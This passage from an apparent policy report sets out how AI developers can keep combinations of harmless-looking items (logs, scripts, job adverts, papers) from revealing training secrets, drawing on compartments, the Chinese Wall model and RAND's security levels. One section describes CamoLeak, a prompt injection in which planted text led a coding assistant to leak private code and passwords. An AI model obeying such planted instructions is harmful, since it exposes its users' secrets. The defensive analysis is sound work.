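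After that, events should prompt most reviews, and a leak is the most urgent. If Larkfield has chosen the plan with the logs and the logs get out, it has to restrict the launch scripts and the optimiser paper at once, at a cost of 9. It can then move the cluster configuration and the invoices back down, because other upgrades now break every set that includes them. The new plan is to upgrade the advertisements, the scripts and the paper, at a total cost of 11. If Larkfield has already published the paper, no upgrade can hide the use of the optimiser.

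Publications by other companies can change the list too. If a competitor describes the same optimiser, Larkfield's own paper may no longer need protection, but Larkfield's training logs could become more revealing to anyone who has read that description. Larkfield should also repeat the red-team exercise when a much better language model becomes available, since the MosaicLeaks experiment suggests that a better model may extract more from the same fragments.

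A regular review, perhaps every three months, would catch gradual changes such as a new dashboard or a supplier that has started working for a rival. It should also lift restrictions on facts that have lost their value, or the number of restricted items will keep growing. Reviewers need to check an item against every set again before moving it back down, because it may be the only upgraded item in a set that the experts added later.

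### Three simpler rules

All of this takes time from people who know the recipe, so a developer may prefer a rule that doesn't need a list of sets. The most familiar rule gives a collection the same label as its most sensitive item, as US agencies normally do with documents. This takes no extra time, but in Larkfield's example every item is in the lowest tier, so the collection stays there too and all six sets remain intact.

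Another option is to restrict a whole repository. Suppose Larkfield's engineering repository holds the cluster configuration, the training logs, the evaluation tables and the launch scripts. Restricting it imposes a burden of 17 and breaks five sets. But the advertisements and invoices are in other departments' folders, so a rival could still combine them with the public tokenizer.

Adding a fixed margin to every score to account for combination is a compromise. Suppose Larkfield scores each item's sensitivity separately and normally upgrades anything that scores 5 or more. The scripts score 4, the logs 3, the configuration and the evaluation tables 2 each, and everything else 1. A margin of 2 moves the scripts and the logs up, at a cost of 11.

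| Rule | Items upgraded | Cost | Revealing sets left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label by the highest item | None | 0 | 6 |
| Margin of 2 for combination | Training logs, launch scripts | 11 | 3 |
| Restrict the engineering repository | Configuration, logs, evaluation tables, scripts | 17 | 1 |
| Restrict every repository | All seven | 23 | 0 |
| Cheapest hitting set, using the logs | Advertisements, configuration, logs, invoices | 11 | 0 |

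The margin of 2 is as burdensome as the least burdensome hitting set, but it leaves half the combinations intact because it upgrades the items that look most sensitive on their own. The margin would have to rise to 4 to upgrade the invoices, and it would then upgrade every other item too.

This comparison favours the hitting set, because it counts only the sets the experts know about. Restricting every repository would also break any set they missed, as long as it included at least one item that wasn't already public. Ashby and colleagues consider restricting everything one of the simplest solutions in databases but often impractical, because everyone who uses the system needs clearance for all of it, and someone has to review less sensitive data before releasing it. The approach can work if only a small share of the data would otherwise have a lower label.

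They also describe a milder version, in which everything starts at the highest level and a reviewer releases individual items on request, much as a telephone operator gives a caller one number but not the whole directory. Larkfield could do this with invoices, which few people ask for, but it would be impractical for launch scripts that engineers open all day.

US guidance on rating information systems also considers aggregation at the level of the whole system. Federal agencies can use the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008). NIST's working draft of a new edition, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), would have agencies first rate the harm that could come from losing each type of information as low,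 moderate or high, and then rate the system that holds it. Agencies would consider aggregation only when rating the system, along with other factors such as critical functions and connections to other systems.

The draft says that some types of information create no privacy risk until someone combines them with others. It also shows that context matters by comparing three lists with the same fields, such as name, address and telephone number. The lists cover newsletter subscribers, people who have applied for retirement benefits, and undercover police officers, and the potential harm from losing each is very different.

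NIST in effect proposes the whole-repository rule, with judgement instead of a fixed margin. An agency can raise the rating of a system whose contents are dangerous together, but the draft is mostly an outline and gives no formula for how far to raise it. Rating each system separately also wouldn't help Larkfield with sets spread across different systems, such as the advertisements and the invoices.

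A developer could restrict the Heron team's own repository as a whole, since few outsiders need it, and use the hitting set procedure only for items that many departments use or that regularly leave the company. Both methods require tiers and a way to enforce them. RAND's scheme of five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a class of attacker, introduces formal data classification at the third level. A developer below that level would have to set up tiers before moving anything between them.

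## How can one person or program be kept from collecting too many pieces?

Moving an item to a higher tier hides it from people who need it as well as from people who might misuse it. Larkfield could instead leave its items in the lowest tier and limit which combinations any one person or program can hold. Engineers who use the launch scripts every day would keep access to them, as long as they didn't also hold the training logs.

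### Counting entries in a staff directory

The simplest limit is a cap on how many pieces each person or program can collect. Suppose Larkfield's staff directory has 600 entries, each with a name, a team and a telephone extension. One entry is harmless, but anyone with 400 could see how Larkfield divides its staff and which projects are growing. Giving the entries a higher sensitivity rating would make the directory useless for finding a colleague's number, so Larkfield lets each employee view up to 50 different entries, and the directory software keeps count.

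The allowance must not reset while the entries are still accurate. If it reset every month, one employee could collect all 600 in a year. Even a permanent allowance only raises the number of people who must cooperate. Eight employees who divided up the directory could collect 400 entries between them. A thief who broke into accounts and took whatever their owners had looked up would need about 13 accounts to get that many if the look-ups were random, because many entries would overlap.

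Counting also works poorly when some entries reveal much more than others. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the US journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes an organisation, XYZ, whose cover story is that it specialises simply in "Language". Someone releases XYZ's real telephone number. A user with low-level access can then use the number to find people who probably work there, and their specialities reveal XYZ's. An allowance of 50 entries wouldn't prevent this, because one telephone number is enough to start the search.

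Ashby and colleagues thought database designers could control associations effectively by labelling data, but considered enforcing quantity limits an open research problem. They survey techniques such as restricting free-form queries and auditing what people look up.

### The Chinese Wall

Counting the items someone has collected doesn't show which ones are dangerous together. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) presents a mathematical model of a rule that takes this into account, based on the practice of financial firms. Under this rule, an analyst who knows one oil company's plans must not advise a competing oil company, but may advise a bank.

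The model groups all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. Each user may open at most one dataset in each class. To enforce this, the computer keeps a table with a row for every user and a column for every file, showing who has opened what.

Suppose the system holds files on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst has opened nothing, so she may start with any company. She chooses Oil Company A. When she asks for Bank A, the system checks her row and finds nothing from another bank, so it opens the file and updates the row. When she asks for Oil Company B, the system finds Oil Company A in her row and refuses. If she had started with Oil Company B, the system would have refused her Oil Company A instead.

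Two analysts with the same job and clearance can therefore get different answers to the same request. Brewer and Nash argue that fixed clearances can't produce this result. If an analyst falls ill, a manager who wants a colleague to take over a client has to know whether that colleague has already opened a competitor's files, and a list of clearances doesn't show that. A record of past access would also have shown that Quist's employee was about to read a second Confidential report.

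Copying can defeat the rule unless the system also controls writing. If one analyst copies Oil Company A's figures into Bank A's file, a colleague who works on Bank A and Oil Company B can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to one company's dataset only if they can't read confidential information about any other company. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, points out that this lets a user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler proposes a looser rule that adds new conflicts as information moves. AI researchers would certainly need something looser, because Brewer and Nash's strict rule would stop them from writing once they had read about two projects.

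The model also requires a firm to have at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, and the firm may need more because analysts choose their companies freely. In Brewer and Nash's example, five analysts each work for a different car maker, but all five have also chosen Oil Company A, so nobody is left to work for Oil Company B.

### From conflict classes to compartments

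Larkfield's items don't divide cleanly into conflict classes. The training logs are dangerous when combined with the launch scripts, and so is the cluster configuration, but the logs and the configuration together reveal nothing. Putting all three in one conflict class would forbid that harmless pair. Larkfield would do better to refuse any request that would complete a revealing set, so an engineer who had opened the logs could open the configuration but not the scripts. Later researchers have also revised the original model. According to *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a chapter that cites a 1989 paper by Lin on this point, Brewer and Nash's proof has a major flaw.

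Larkfield would still have to upgrade the job advertisements, because they are public and everyone already has them. It could then divide the other six items into two bundles, one with the configuration, the logs, the evaluation tables and the invoices, and the other with the launch scripts and the optimiser paper. Neither bundle contains a revealing set, so all six items could stay in the lowest tier if nobody held both bundles. The only upgrading cost would then be 2 for the advertisements, compared with 11 for the cheapest upgrading plan.

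An engineer who starts a training run would normally read the log to see whether it is working, but under this arrangement the log is in the other bundle. Larkfield could avoid this problem by separating whole projects, so that an engineer on Heron sees everything about Heron and nothing about the new optimiser. Heron would then be a compartment, a body of information open only to named people, whatever their general level of access. A thief who broke into a Heron engineer's account could still learn Heron's secret, but not the optimiser's.

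### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle of their security framework, which they adapted from an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights. Twenty experts, ten at a workshop in May 2025 and ten working remotely in their own time, rated which attacks were feasible for each class of attacker and how well various security measures would work. The team compared the feasibility ratings with the effectiveness ratings to see where a proposed security level was too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts.

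The final framework covers 44 types of attack, including 38 from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include methods that could be enough to steal an idea but not a weight file, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing out a secret in friendly conversation.

The compartments become stricter from one insight security level to the next, as the attackers become more capable.

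| Level | Attacker, in rough terms | Compartments |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | None |
| ISL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments with access lists, codewords, monitoring and automatic enforcement |
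| ISL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys; the operating system tracks copies of sensitive files |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the detailed requirements as a rough "center of mass" of expert judgement and published work, and they warn against using them as a compliance checklist. They do not try to measure the damage from losing a particular insight, and their ratings cover attacks and defences, not the combined value of two assets. A developer can therefore use the framework to decide how strong the barriers between its assets should be, but not to identify which assets are dangerous to keep together.

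They suggest drawing boundaries according to who needs access and whether the information is in code, documents or people's heads, with tighter limits for insights that transfer easily or stay valuable for a long time. A developer that has listed its revealing sets could check the boundaries by counting how many sets fall entirely inside one compartment. If Larkfield gave each department its own compartment, engineering would hold two complete sets, logs with scripts and configuration with scripts. Neither of the two bundles above would contain a complete set, but using them would separate engineers from their logs.

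### One request at three levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company, FrontierOrg, which has a recipe for training models with much less compute than its competitors use. Dr Chen works on the data curation team. To decide which data to prioritise, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mixture of training data.

At ISL2, Chen can't open the training team's repository, so she asks her manager, who asks the training team's leader. The leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data and leaves out the recipe because Chen doesn't need it. This protection depends on managers using good judgement, but someone who broke into Chen's account would get only her own team's material and whatever colleagues had sent her.

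At ISL3, the training team's compartment has the codeword ALPINE and Chen's has SUMMIT. The person responsible for ALPINE must authorise the transfer. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that logs it. The monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before.

At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators who may know the request exists but may not see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary in their own secure building, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it on a removable drive to a handover point, and someone wipes the drive afterwards. Nobody may work in both compartments at once, and people who transfer between them must first complete a cooling-off period. Participants in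 the study disagreed about whether restrictions this burdensome were worthwhile.

Chen gets much the same summary at all three levels, but the levels differ in how hard it is for her, or for someone who has taken over her account, to get anything more. Summaries can also reveal more when combined. In the four-choice recipe, suppose each summary lets the reader rule out half of the remaining combinations. One summary leaves 2,048, far too many for a rival that can do 100 runs, but six leave only 64. The ISL3 system raises an alert about the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT, but the sixth might look routine. Whoever is responsible for ALPINE should therefore keep every summary sent from it and read each new one alongside the earlier ones.

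Brewer and Nash leave the same gap. Their model lets everyone read "sanitized" information, which is information with anything that identifies the company removed. They set aside what a reader could infer from it.

How much a summary reveals also depends on what the reader already knows. Chen knows which data FrontierOrg uses, so she may learn more from the summary than a stranger would. The researcher who writes it would need to know what SUMMIT holds to judge this, but the compartments are supposed to prevent that. Stricter separation means fewer people can tell when too much information has passed between two compartments. FrontierOrg could let a very small group see both compartments, but a thief would then have good reason to target that group.

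### Measures aimed at combinations

Most of RAND's security measures, such as encrypting laptops, would be sensible even if combining files never made them more dangerous. A few of the ISL3 measures deal directly with the danger of combining them.

RAND recommends that the monitoring system raise an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. This is the closest RAND comes to the Brewer and Nash table, because the alert depends on what a person has already taken. But the alert comes after some of the copying, whereas the Chinese Wall blocks the request that would create the conflict. The alert also works only if the system recognises the material, and Ding got past Google's monitoring by pasting text and screenshots into a notes app. At ISL3, RAND would also limit screenshots and copying into unapproved applications. At ISL4, the operating system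 would mark any file made from a sensitive one and block attempts to save it anywhere unauthorised. These controls don't stop a person from reading two files and remembering them.

A company can also assemble sensitive components only when a job needs them. Larkfield could keep Heron's data mixture, its optimiser settings and its rules for grading proofs in three separate stores. Its software would combine them at the start of a training run, then delete or lock the combined version. Fewer complete copies would then exist, and each would exist for a shorter time. Larkfield would have to check its logs, because many training programs print all their settings at the start of a run, which would leave a permanent copy of the combined settings.

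RAND also recommends splitting the most sensitive encryption keys among several people, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to use a key. This works like the two sheets of paper that together gave the digit 7. Keys are easier to protect this way than recipes, because a person with too few shares can't guess the rest from experience.

Finally, each compartment gets a codeword with no obvious meaning, and only authorised people may see the list that links codewords to their subjects. This hides what a project is about, but the codeword still shows which items belong together, as the name Heron did. RAND's codewords appear in access controls, confidentiality agreements, support tickets and internal messages, and anyone who stole a batch of tickets could sort them by codeword. Larkfield should at least keep its codewords out of advertisements and suppliers' invoices.

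### Accounts that can see everything

There are usually good reasons to give a few accounts access to every compartment. For example, an executive who decides which project gets more processors has to know how all the projects are going. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list executives' memories and slides for company leaders among the places where insights end up. They also accept that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes the ISL5 ban on working in two top compartments particularly hard to follow.

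Larkfield could tell its executives about results and costs without describing methods. They can make a budget decision from a slide stating that Heron has raised contract-review scores by six points and needs 2,000 more processors, with no mention of proofs. The chief scientist will probably still know everything, and Larkfield has to protect that person's account and devices accordingly.

System administrators need access because they repair the machines that hold the files. At ISL3, RAND would give them privileges only for a specific task and a limited time. At ISL4, the most sensitive material requires two people to act together. The operating system also stops a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another.

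A company-wide search tool has to index every document. It may block a user from opening a restricted document but still show the title or a line of text. Titles alone can be sensitive, and the National Security Council went to court to protect a list of them. Larkfield could build a separate index for each compartment, in line with RAND's ISL4 advice to share as few databases and services as possible between the most sensitive compartments. Employees would then find less when they searched.

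Backups can bring compartmented material back together without anyone noticing. Larkfield might keep Heron and the optimiser project apart but copy both to the same server every night under one administrator's password. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that extra copies may get less monitoring and protection than the originals. At ISL4, each compartment encrypts its backups with its own keys, so stealing one key doesn't open the other compartments' backups.

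Suppliers may hold even more pieces than an administrator does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name cloud providers, chat services, code-hosting sites, contractors, and security tools that can read the codebase. The security tools are a problem because software that looks for people collecting from several compartments may itself need access to all of them. At ISL5, a developer uses different suppliers for different compartments, so that one compromised supplier is less likely to expose everything. A smaller company could start by checking whether its monitoring software needs the contents of files or only a record of who opened them.

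### AI assistants as collectors

An AI coding assistant is more useful if it can read the whole codebase, but then it has wider access than any of the engineers who use it. Suppose an engineer on Larkfield's speech team asks why a training run keeps failing, and the assistant suggests a fix it found in Heron's code. The engineer has learned part of Heron's method without opening a Heron file, and the access log contains only routine activity by the assistant.

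Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such leaks can happen by accident or because an attacker exploits the assistant. They cite CamoLeak, a vulnerability in GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. An attacker could extract source code and passwords from a victim's private repositories by planting instructions in text that the assistant would read, a technique called prompt injection.

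Brewer and Nash dealt with a simpler version of this problem decades earlier. Their model counts a program's access as access by the person it is working for. Otherwise an analyst could open one oil company's files with one program and its competitor's with another. Larkfield could likewise let an assistant open only the files its user may open, and add each file it opens to that user's record. An engineer who runs ten AI agents should have one record for all ten. If each agent had its own record, the agents could together collect a revealing set that no single record would show.

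This works when the assistant looks up files as it needs them, but not when Larkfield has trained it on those files. What the model learned from them is mixed together in its weights, so nobody can reliably remove what came from Heron's files when a speech engineer asks a question. From ISL2 upwards, RAND recommends that developers review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the insights. Each compartment might therefore need its own assistant, trained only on that compartment's material.

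RAND's ISL4 rules also ban assistants that send code to an outside company. Larkfield could obey that ban by running an assistant on its own machines, but an assistant that could read every compartment would still let someone collect everything from one place.

### What developers do now

There is little public evidence about how AI developers limit access inside their own companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most frontier developers might already have the ISL1 and ISL2 measures in place, but they report no survey of developers. Other parts of their work cast doubt on whether most developers have compartments. In the FrontierOrg story, they label ISL1 "current best practice", and at that level any employee who can log in can read the whole recipe. They also describe ISL2's need-to-know sharing as a real departure from the open culture of many organisations. Developers may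 have adopted ISL2's rules on encryption and devices sooner than its limits on sharing.

The evidence from the Ding trial is more detailed, but it is several years old and concerns only Google. The company denied Ding access to some documents and, according to his lawyers, left many others open to much of its staff.

A developer could help outsiders judge its protection by publishing how many accounts, including those of software and AI agents, can read the files of every major project. An ISL3 developer should be able to work this out from its access lists. Outsiders would learn little from the number about how the developer trains its models, though a thief might infer from a very low one that only a few people are worth approaching.

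## How should papers, job advertisements and required disclosures be reviewed?

Larkfield can protect papers and job advertisements only before release, because tiers and compartments don't help once material is published. It can close an account or restrict a folder, but it can't take back a paper. Once a job advertisement is online, recruitment sites copy it, archives keep it long after the job is filled, and anyone can read it alongside everything else Larkfield has published.

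US courts have also treated publication as hard to undo. According to *Classification of Compilations of Information*, an appeals court upheld an espionage conviction in 1978 and approved the judge's instruction to the jury that information about weapons did not relate to the national defence if Congress or the Defense Department had made it public and anyone could lawfully find it. A company that publishes a trade secret also loses legal protection for it.

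An ordinary review asks whether an item gives anything away. Cumulative review asks what the item adds to everything already public.

### How cumulative review works

The reviewer has to consider what a reader might already know. Quist told classifiers to assume an expert who knows everything already released on the subject. A developer's reviewer should assume a reader who knows more than that, because a rival also reads other companies' papers, suppliers' announcements and leaked files.

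The review has five steps:

1. Keep a record of everything public that bears on a protected fact, including expired advertisements, conference talks and posts by staff.
2. Add what other departments plan to publish soon, and anything the law will require.
3. Estimate how confident the imagined reader could be of each protected fact from the record alone.
4. Estimate it again with the new item included. The difference is what the item adds.
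5. If the item would make the reader too confident, change it, delay it or decide to accept the disclosure. Then update the record.

Only the few people allowed to see the list of revealing sets can do this review. A recruiter would send them a draft job advertisement and might get it back with one phrase changed and no explanation.

### Three advertisements and a paper

Suppose Larkfield discovers that unedited court hearings, in which people interrupt and correct each other, make its model better at finding weak points in a legal argument. Suppose also that official transcripts don't help because they leave the interruptions out, so Larkfield makes its own from recordings. Over six months it prepares four items for publication.

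| Month | Item | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| January | Advertisement for a speech engineer who can separate overlapping voices | A product for telephone calls |
| March | Advertisement for a former court reporter to check transcripts | A transcription service for law firms |
| May | Advertisement for an engineer to prepare transcripts as training data for the main model | Podcasts and online videos |
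| June | Conference paper showing that a small model reasons better after training on radio debates than on edited prose | Academic interest |

Each item would pass an ordinary review because, on its own, it has a more likely explanation than the secret. A rival with all four could work out what Larkfield is doing. Without the January advertisement, the rival would probably buy official transcripts. Without the March one, it wouldn't know to try courts, and without the May one, it would expect a transcription service. The paper gives it a reason to think that this improves reasoning.

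Some invented numbers show why reviewing items one at a time fails. Suppose the imagined reader starts by giving the secret a 1 per cent chance of being true, and each item is four times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. After n items,

odds that the secret is true = (1 ÷ 99) × 4ⁿ

| Items the reader has seen | Reader's confidence in the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Any one | 4% |
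| Any two | 14% |
| Any three | 39% |
| All four | 72% |

A reviewer who considers only the paper finds that it raises the reader's confidence from 1 to 4 per cent, while a reviewer with the full record finds that it raises it from 39 to 72 per cent. If Larkfield's limit is 50 per cent, the paper completes a revealing set because it takes the reader's confidence past that limit.

The formula assumes that each item is independent evidence. But a transcription service for law firms would explain both the January and March advertisements, so together they would probably raise the reader's confidence to less than 14 per cent. The limit is also a matter of judgement, because a rival with plenty of compute might test the idea at 39 per cent confidence.

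In January, Larkfield could have kept the four items from being pieced together by changing any one of them. The easiest change would have been to advertise for an "experienced transcriber" instead of a former court reporter. By June, only the paper can still be changed, so the researchers have to make up for choices the recruiters made months earlier. The record should therefore include planned releases.

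### Options for the paper

Deleting the old advertisements would achieve little, since copies exist and someone might notice the deletion. Larkfield could instead reword the paper, perhaps by leaving out the comparison with edited prose. But if the new version were still twice as likely to appear if the secret is true as if it is false, the reader's confidence in the secret would reach 56 per cent. To keep that confidence below 50 per cent, Larkfield would have to reduce the ratio to about one and a half, and by then the paper might not be worth publishing. Rewording works better for advertisements, because applicants can learn the details at an interview.

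Rewording should also not deceive readers. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend planting slightly altered versions of sensitive internal documents so that a developer can trace a leak. Doing the same in a conference paper would mislead researchers who relied on it.

Delaying the paper helps only if the secret will soon lose its value, because the paper will reveal just as much when it comes out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If Larkfield will release the new model in September, holding the paper until then would deny rivals a three-month head start. But the authors might lose the credit if another team published first.

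A third option is to merge the result into a larger release. In a long report comparing twenty kinds of training text, the radio debates would be one line in a table, and a reader would have less reason to connect them with courts. But merging can also make links more obvious. If Larkfield had put its three advertisements on one page under the heading "Transcripts team", the rival could have connected them more easily.

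Finally, Larkfield can publish the paper unchanged, which makes sense if the secret will soon come out anyway or if the benefits of publishing are large enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should share, but accept that some could be published to advance scientific understanding. Larkfield should write down when and how it expects the secret to come out, so that "everyone will know soon" doesn't become an excuse for skipping the review.

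### What silence reveals

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign physics journals in a library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and he wanted to see how others had responded. He found no response, and he also found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flyorov concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

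The silence was deliberate, as American scientists had run a voluntary system for holding back papers on fission since 1940. Withholding each paper kept its contents secret, but the disappearance of so many showed that the subject had become important. Flyorov's inference was correct, though it's unclear how much difference it made, because Soviet spies had already reported on British research into a bomb.

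Silence is a quantity effect, since one missing paper means very little but the evidence builds as a gap lengthens. Suppose Larkfield's researchers publish an average of six papers a year on legal reasoning, at random intervals. By chance, they would publish nothing in about 22 per cent of three-month periods, 5 per cent of six-month periods and one in 400 year-long periods. A rival that keeps count would start to suspect after about six months that the gap was not due to chance.

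A company can reduce this signal by delaying every paper in a broad field by the same amount. This produces one gap when the rule begins, after which papers appear at the usual rate. If Larkfield delays only its papers on court hearings, the gap will point to the topic it wants to hide. Delaying the whole field reveals less, but it also delays far more harmless research.

People notice a missing disclosure most easily when someone has promised to publish it. In April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released its new model without the safety document expected under its promises to governments. Google published a six-page version three weeks after releasing a preview of the model. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), British lawmakers complained that the document had no substantive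 detail about external evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part.

The missing document led critics to suspect that Google was putting speed before transparency. They could not tell from its absence whether the tests had gone badly, had not finished or had not been written up, or how Google had trained the model. Flyorov could infer more because he knew what the missing authors had been working on.

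Sudden edits can reveal more than gaps, because a reader can compare the two versions. If Larkfield removed "Heron" from its advertisements the week after a leak, anyone with an archived copy would see which word mattered. Larkfield would do better to change the wording when it next posts those jobs, and to remove project names from all its advertisements at the same time.

### What developers do

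Google has tightened its rules on publishing AI research at least twice. In 2023, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, it decided to release AI papers only after it had a chance to use their findings in its products. It did so partly because it was concerned that its published research had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company had placed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals, according to a summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo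 covered "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to details reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which also quoted one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

According to the joshuaberkowitz.us blog post *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the process showed researchers early which work they could publish, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year.

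A six-month embargo is close to the uniform delay described above if Google applies it to every paper in the category. But the reported aim was to keep a competitive advantage, and nothing in the accounts suggests that reviewers compare a new paper with what Google has already published. An embargo would delay Larkfield's paper on radio debates, but someone would still have to notice what the paper revealed when combined with the advertisements.

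Reviewers can also use their power to hide embarrassing results. Former researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A source close to DeepMind replied that the lab does not block security research but gives affected companies time to fix a flaw first, according to El Balad's Arabic account, *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*.

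Requiring reviewers to name the protected fact, and the other items that would help reveal it, would make it easier to spot when aggregation risk is being used as an excuse to block an unwelcome paper. A paper showing that a company's model is less safe than a competitor's may hurt sales, but it rarely adds the last detail needed to work out how the model was trained. If a reviewer can't name the protected fact and the other items, the paper should go ahead unless there is another good reason to hold it.

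Later reports describe AI companies more broadly publishing less research, but they don't say whether DeepMind has changed its embargo. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was encouraging academics to publish openly because frontier companies were publishing less. The blog Roughly Daily quotes a *Science* article on leading AI start-ups "barely publishing their research".

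Google relaxed a related restriction in 2026. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain imposed a lifetime ban on criticising the company, even after staff left. On 3 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer included the ban, though existing contracts stayed the same. British law already overrides any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, for example about a crime or a danger to health and safety. A review of papers and posts needs the same exception, or a company could use it to delay a whistleblower.

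RAND's framework introduces publication review only at ISL4, its second-strictest level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that developers review papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive insights, and give staff guidance on what they can safely share. They list this among several restrictions on employees' activities, including limits on travel and remote work.

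Waiting until ISL4 seems late, because even the weakest attacker in the framework can read everything a developer publishes. A developer at ISL3 would have codewords and monitored compartments but no formal check on its conference papers. Security training, which starts at ISL2, may prevent some mistakes, but a general course can't teach a recruiter that court reporters are a sensitive subject. RAND's trigger for review would probably miss that advertisement too, because it touches on a sensitive insight only when read with the other items. A company well below ISL4 could start with a smaller cumulative review that covers only advertisements and papers.

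### Disclosures the law requires

Developers can't withhold every detail that could reveal something sensitive when combined with others, because the law requires them to disclose some. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks for the main sources of data, including the largest public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, which for most developers means the top 10 per cent by volume.

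The law accounts for trade secrets mainly by limiting the detail required in the summary. According to the act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. The template uses only broad ranges for the amount of text, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Even if an outsider knew the model's parameter count, a range that wide would leave any estimate of its training compute uncertain by a factor of 10,000. Coarse figures like this protect against combinations even when nobody has listed which pieces of information would be revealing together.

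If Larkfield sold its model in Europe, the summary would probably have to mention court recordings as a data source. It would not have to explain that they improve legal reasoning or that the interruptions matter. Larkfield's reviewers should therefore treat the summary as public from the start. Once the summary disclosed the court recordings, the March advertisement would reveal almost nothing new, but the paper on radio debates would become more dangerous because it suggests why Larkfield wanted the recordings.

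California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) concerns safety more than data. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

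Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a similar framework from 2027 and also allows redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

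None of the three laws has a specific rule on combinations. A developer could still argue that a harmless-looking detail is part of a combination trade secret, which courts recognise, or that it would help an attacker who already had other details. But this is hard to explain in public without revealing more. Suppose Larkfield became large enough for California's law to apply and removed an outside evaluator's name from its report. Explaining that the evaluator specialises in courtroom speech would reveal more than the name would. Larkfield could publish a short reason, such as "trade secret", and record the full set of items in the copy it keeps for five years, so that a regulator or court could later check whether the claim was specific and plausible.

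A developer covered by all three laws will have to publish several documents about the same model, perhaps written by different teams. If one team redacts a detail that another has already published, a rival comparing the documents could learn both the detail and that the company considered it sensitive. The same reviewers should therefore read all the drafts together before any are published.

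## What does protection against combination cost, and when is it not worth paying?

A reviewer who considers a developer's papers, advertisements and redactions together will soon find that almost any item could help complete a group that reveals a protected fact. Suppose Larkfield has 1,000 items in its lowest tier, which can form about 166 million groups of three. If one group in a million is revealing, there are about 166 revealing groups, and if they are spread at random, they include about 390 of the 1,000 items. If one group in 100,000 is revealing, they include more than 990.

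Nearly everything a developer holds might therefore be combined with something, so a reviewer who accepts that as a reason for restriction will restrict nearly everything. Restricting one member of each set is enough, which in the first case means at most 166 items instead of 390. But Larkfield can limit its restrictions this way only if someone has listed the sets. Without any listed sets, a reviewer's claim that an item might be combined with something is the kind that Pozen criticised as hard to falsify.

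According to *Security Classification of Information*, which covers US government practice, the final major step in deciding whether to classify something is to weigh the risks of disclosure against its benefits. When items are sensitive in combination, the costs of restricting them add up, but the benefits overlap. In the eight-item example, upgrading everything cost 23, but a plan costing 11 broke the same sets.

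### What over-restriction costs

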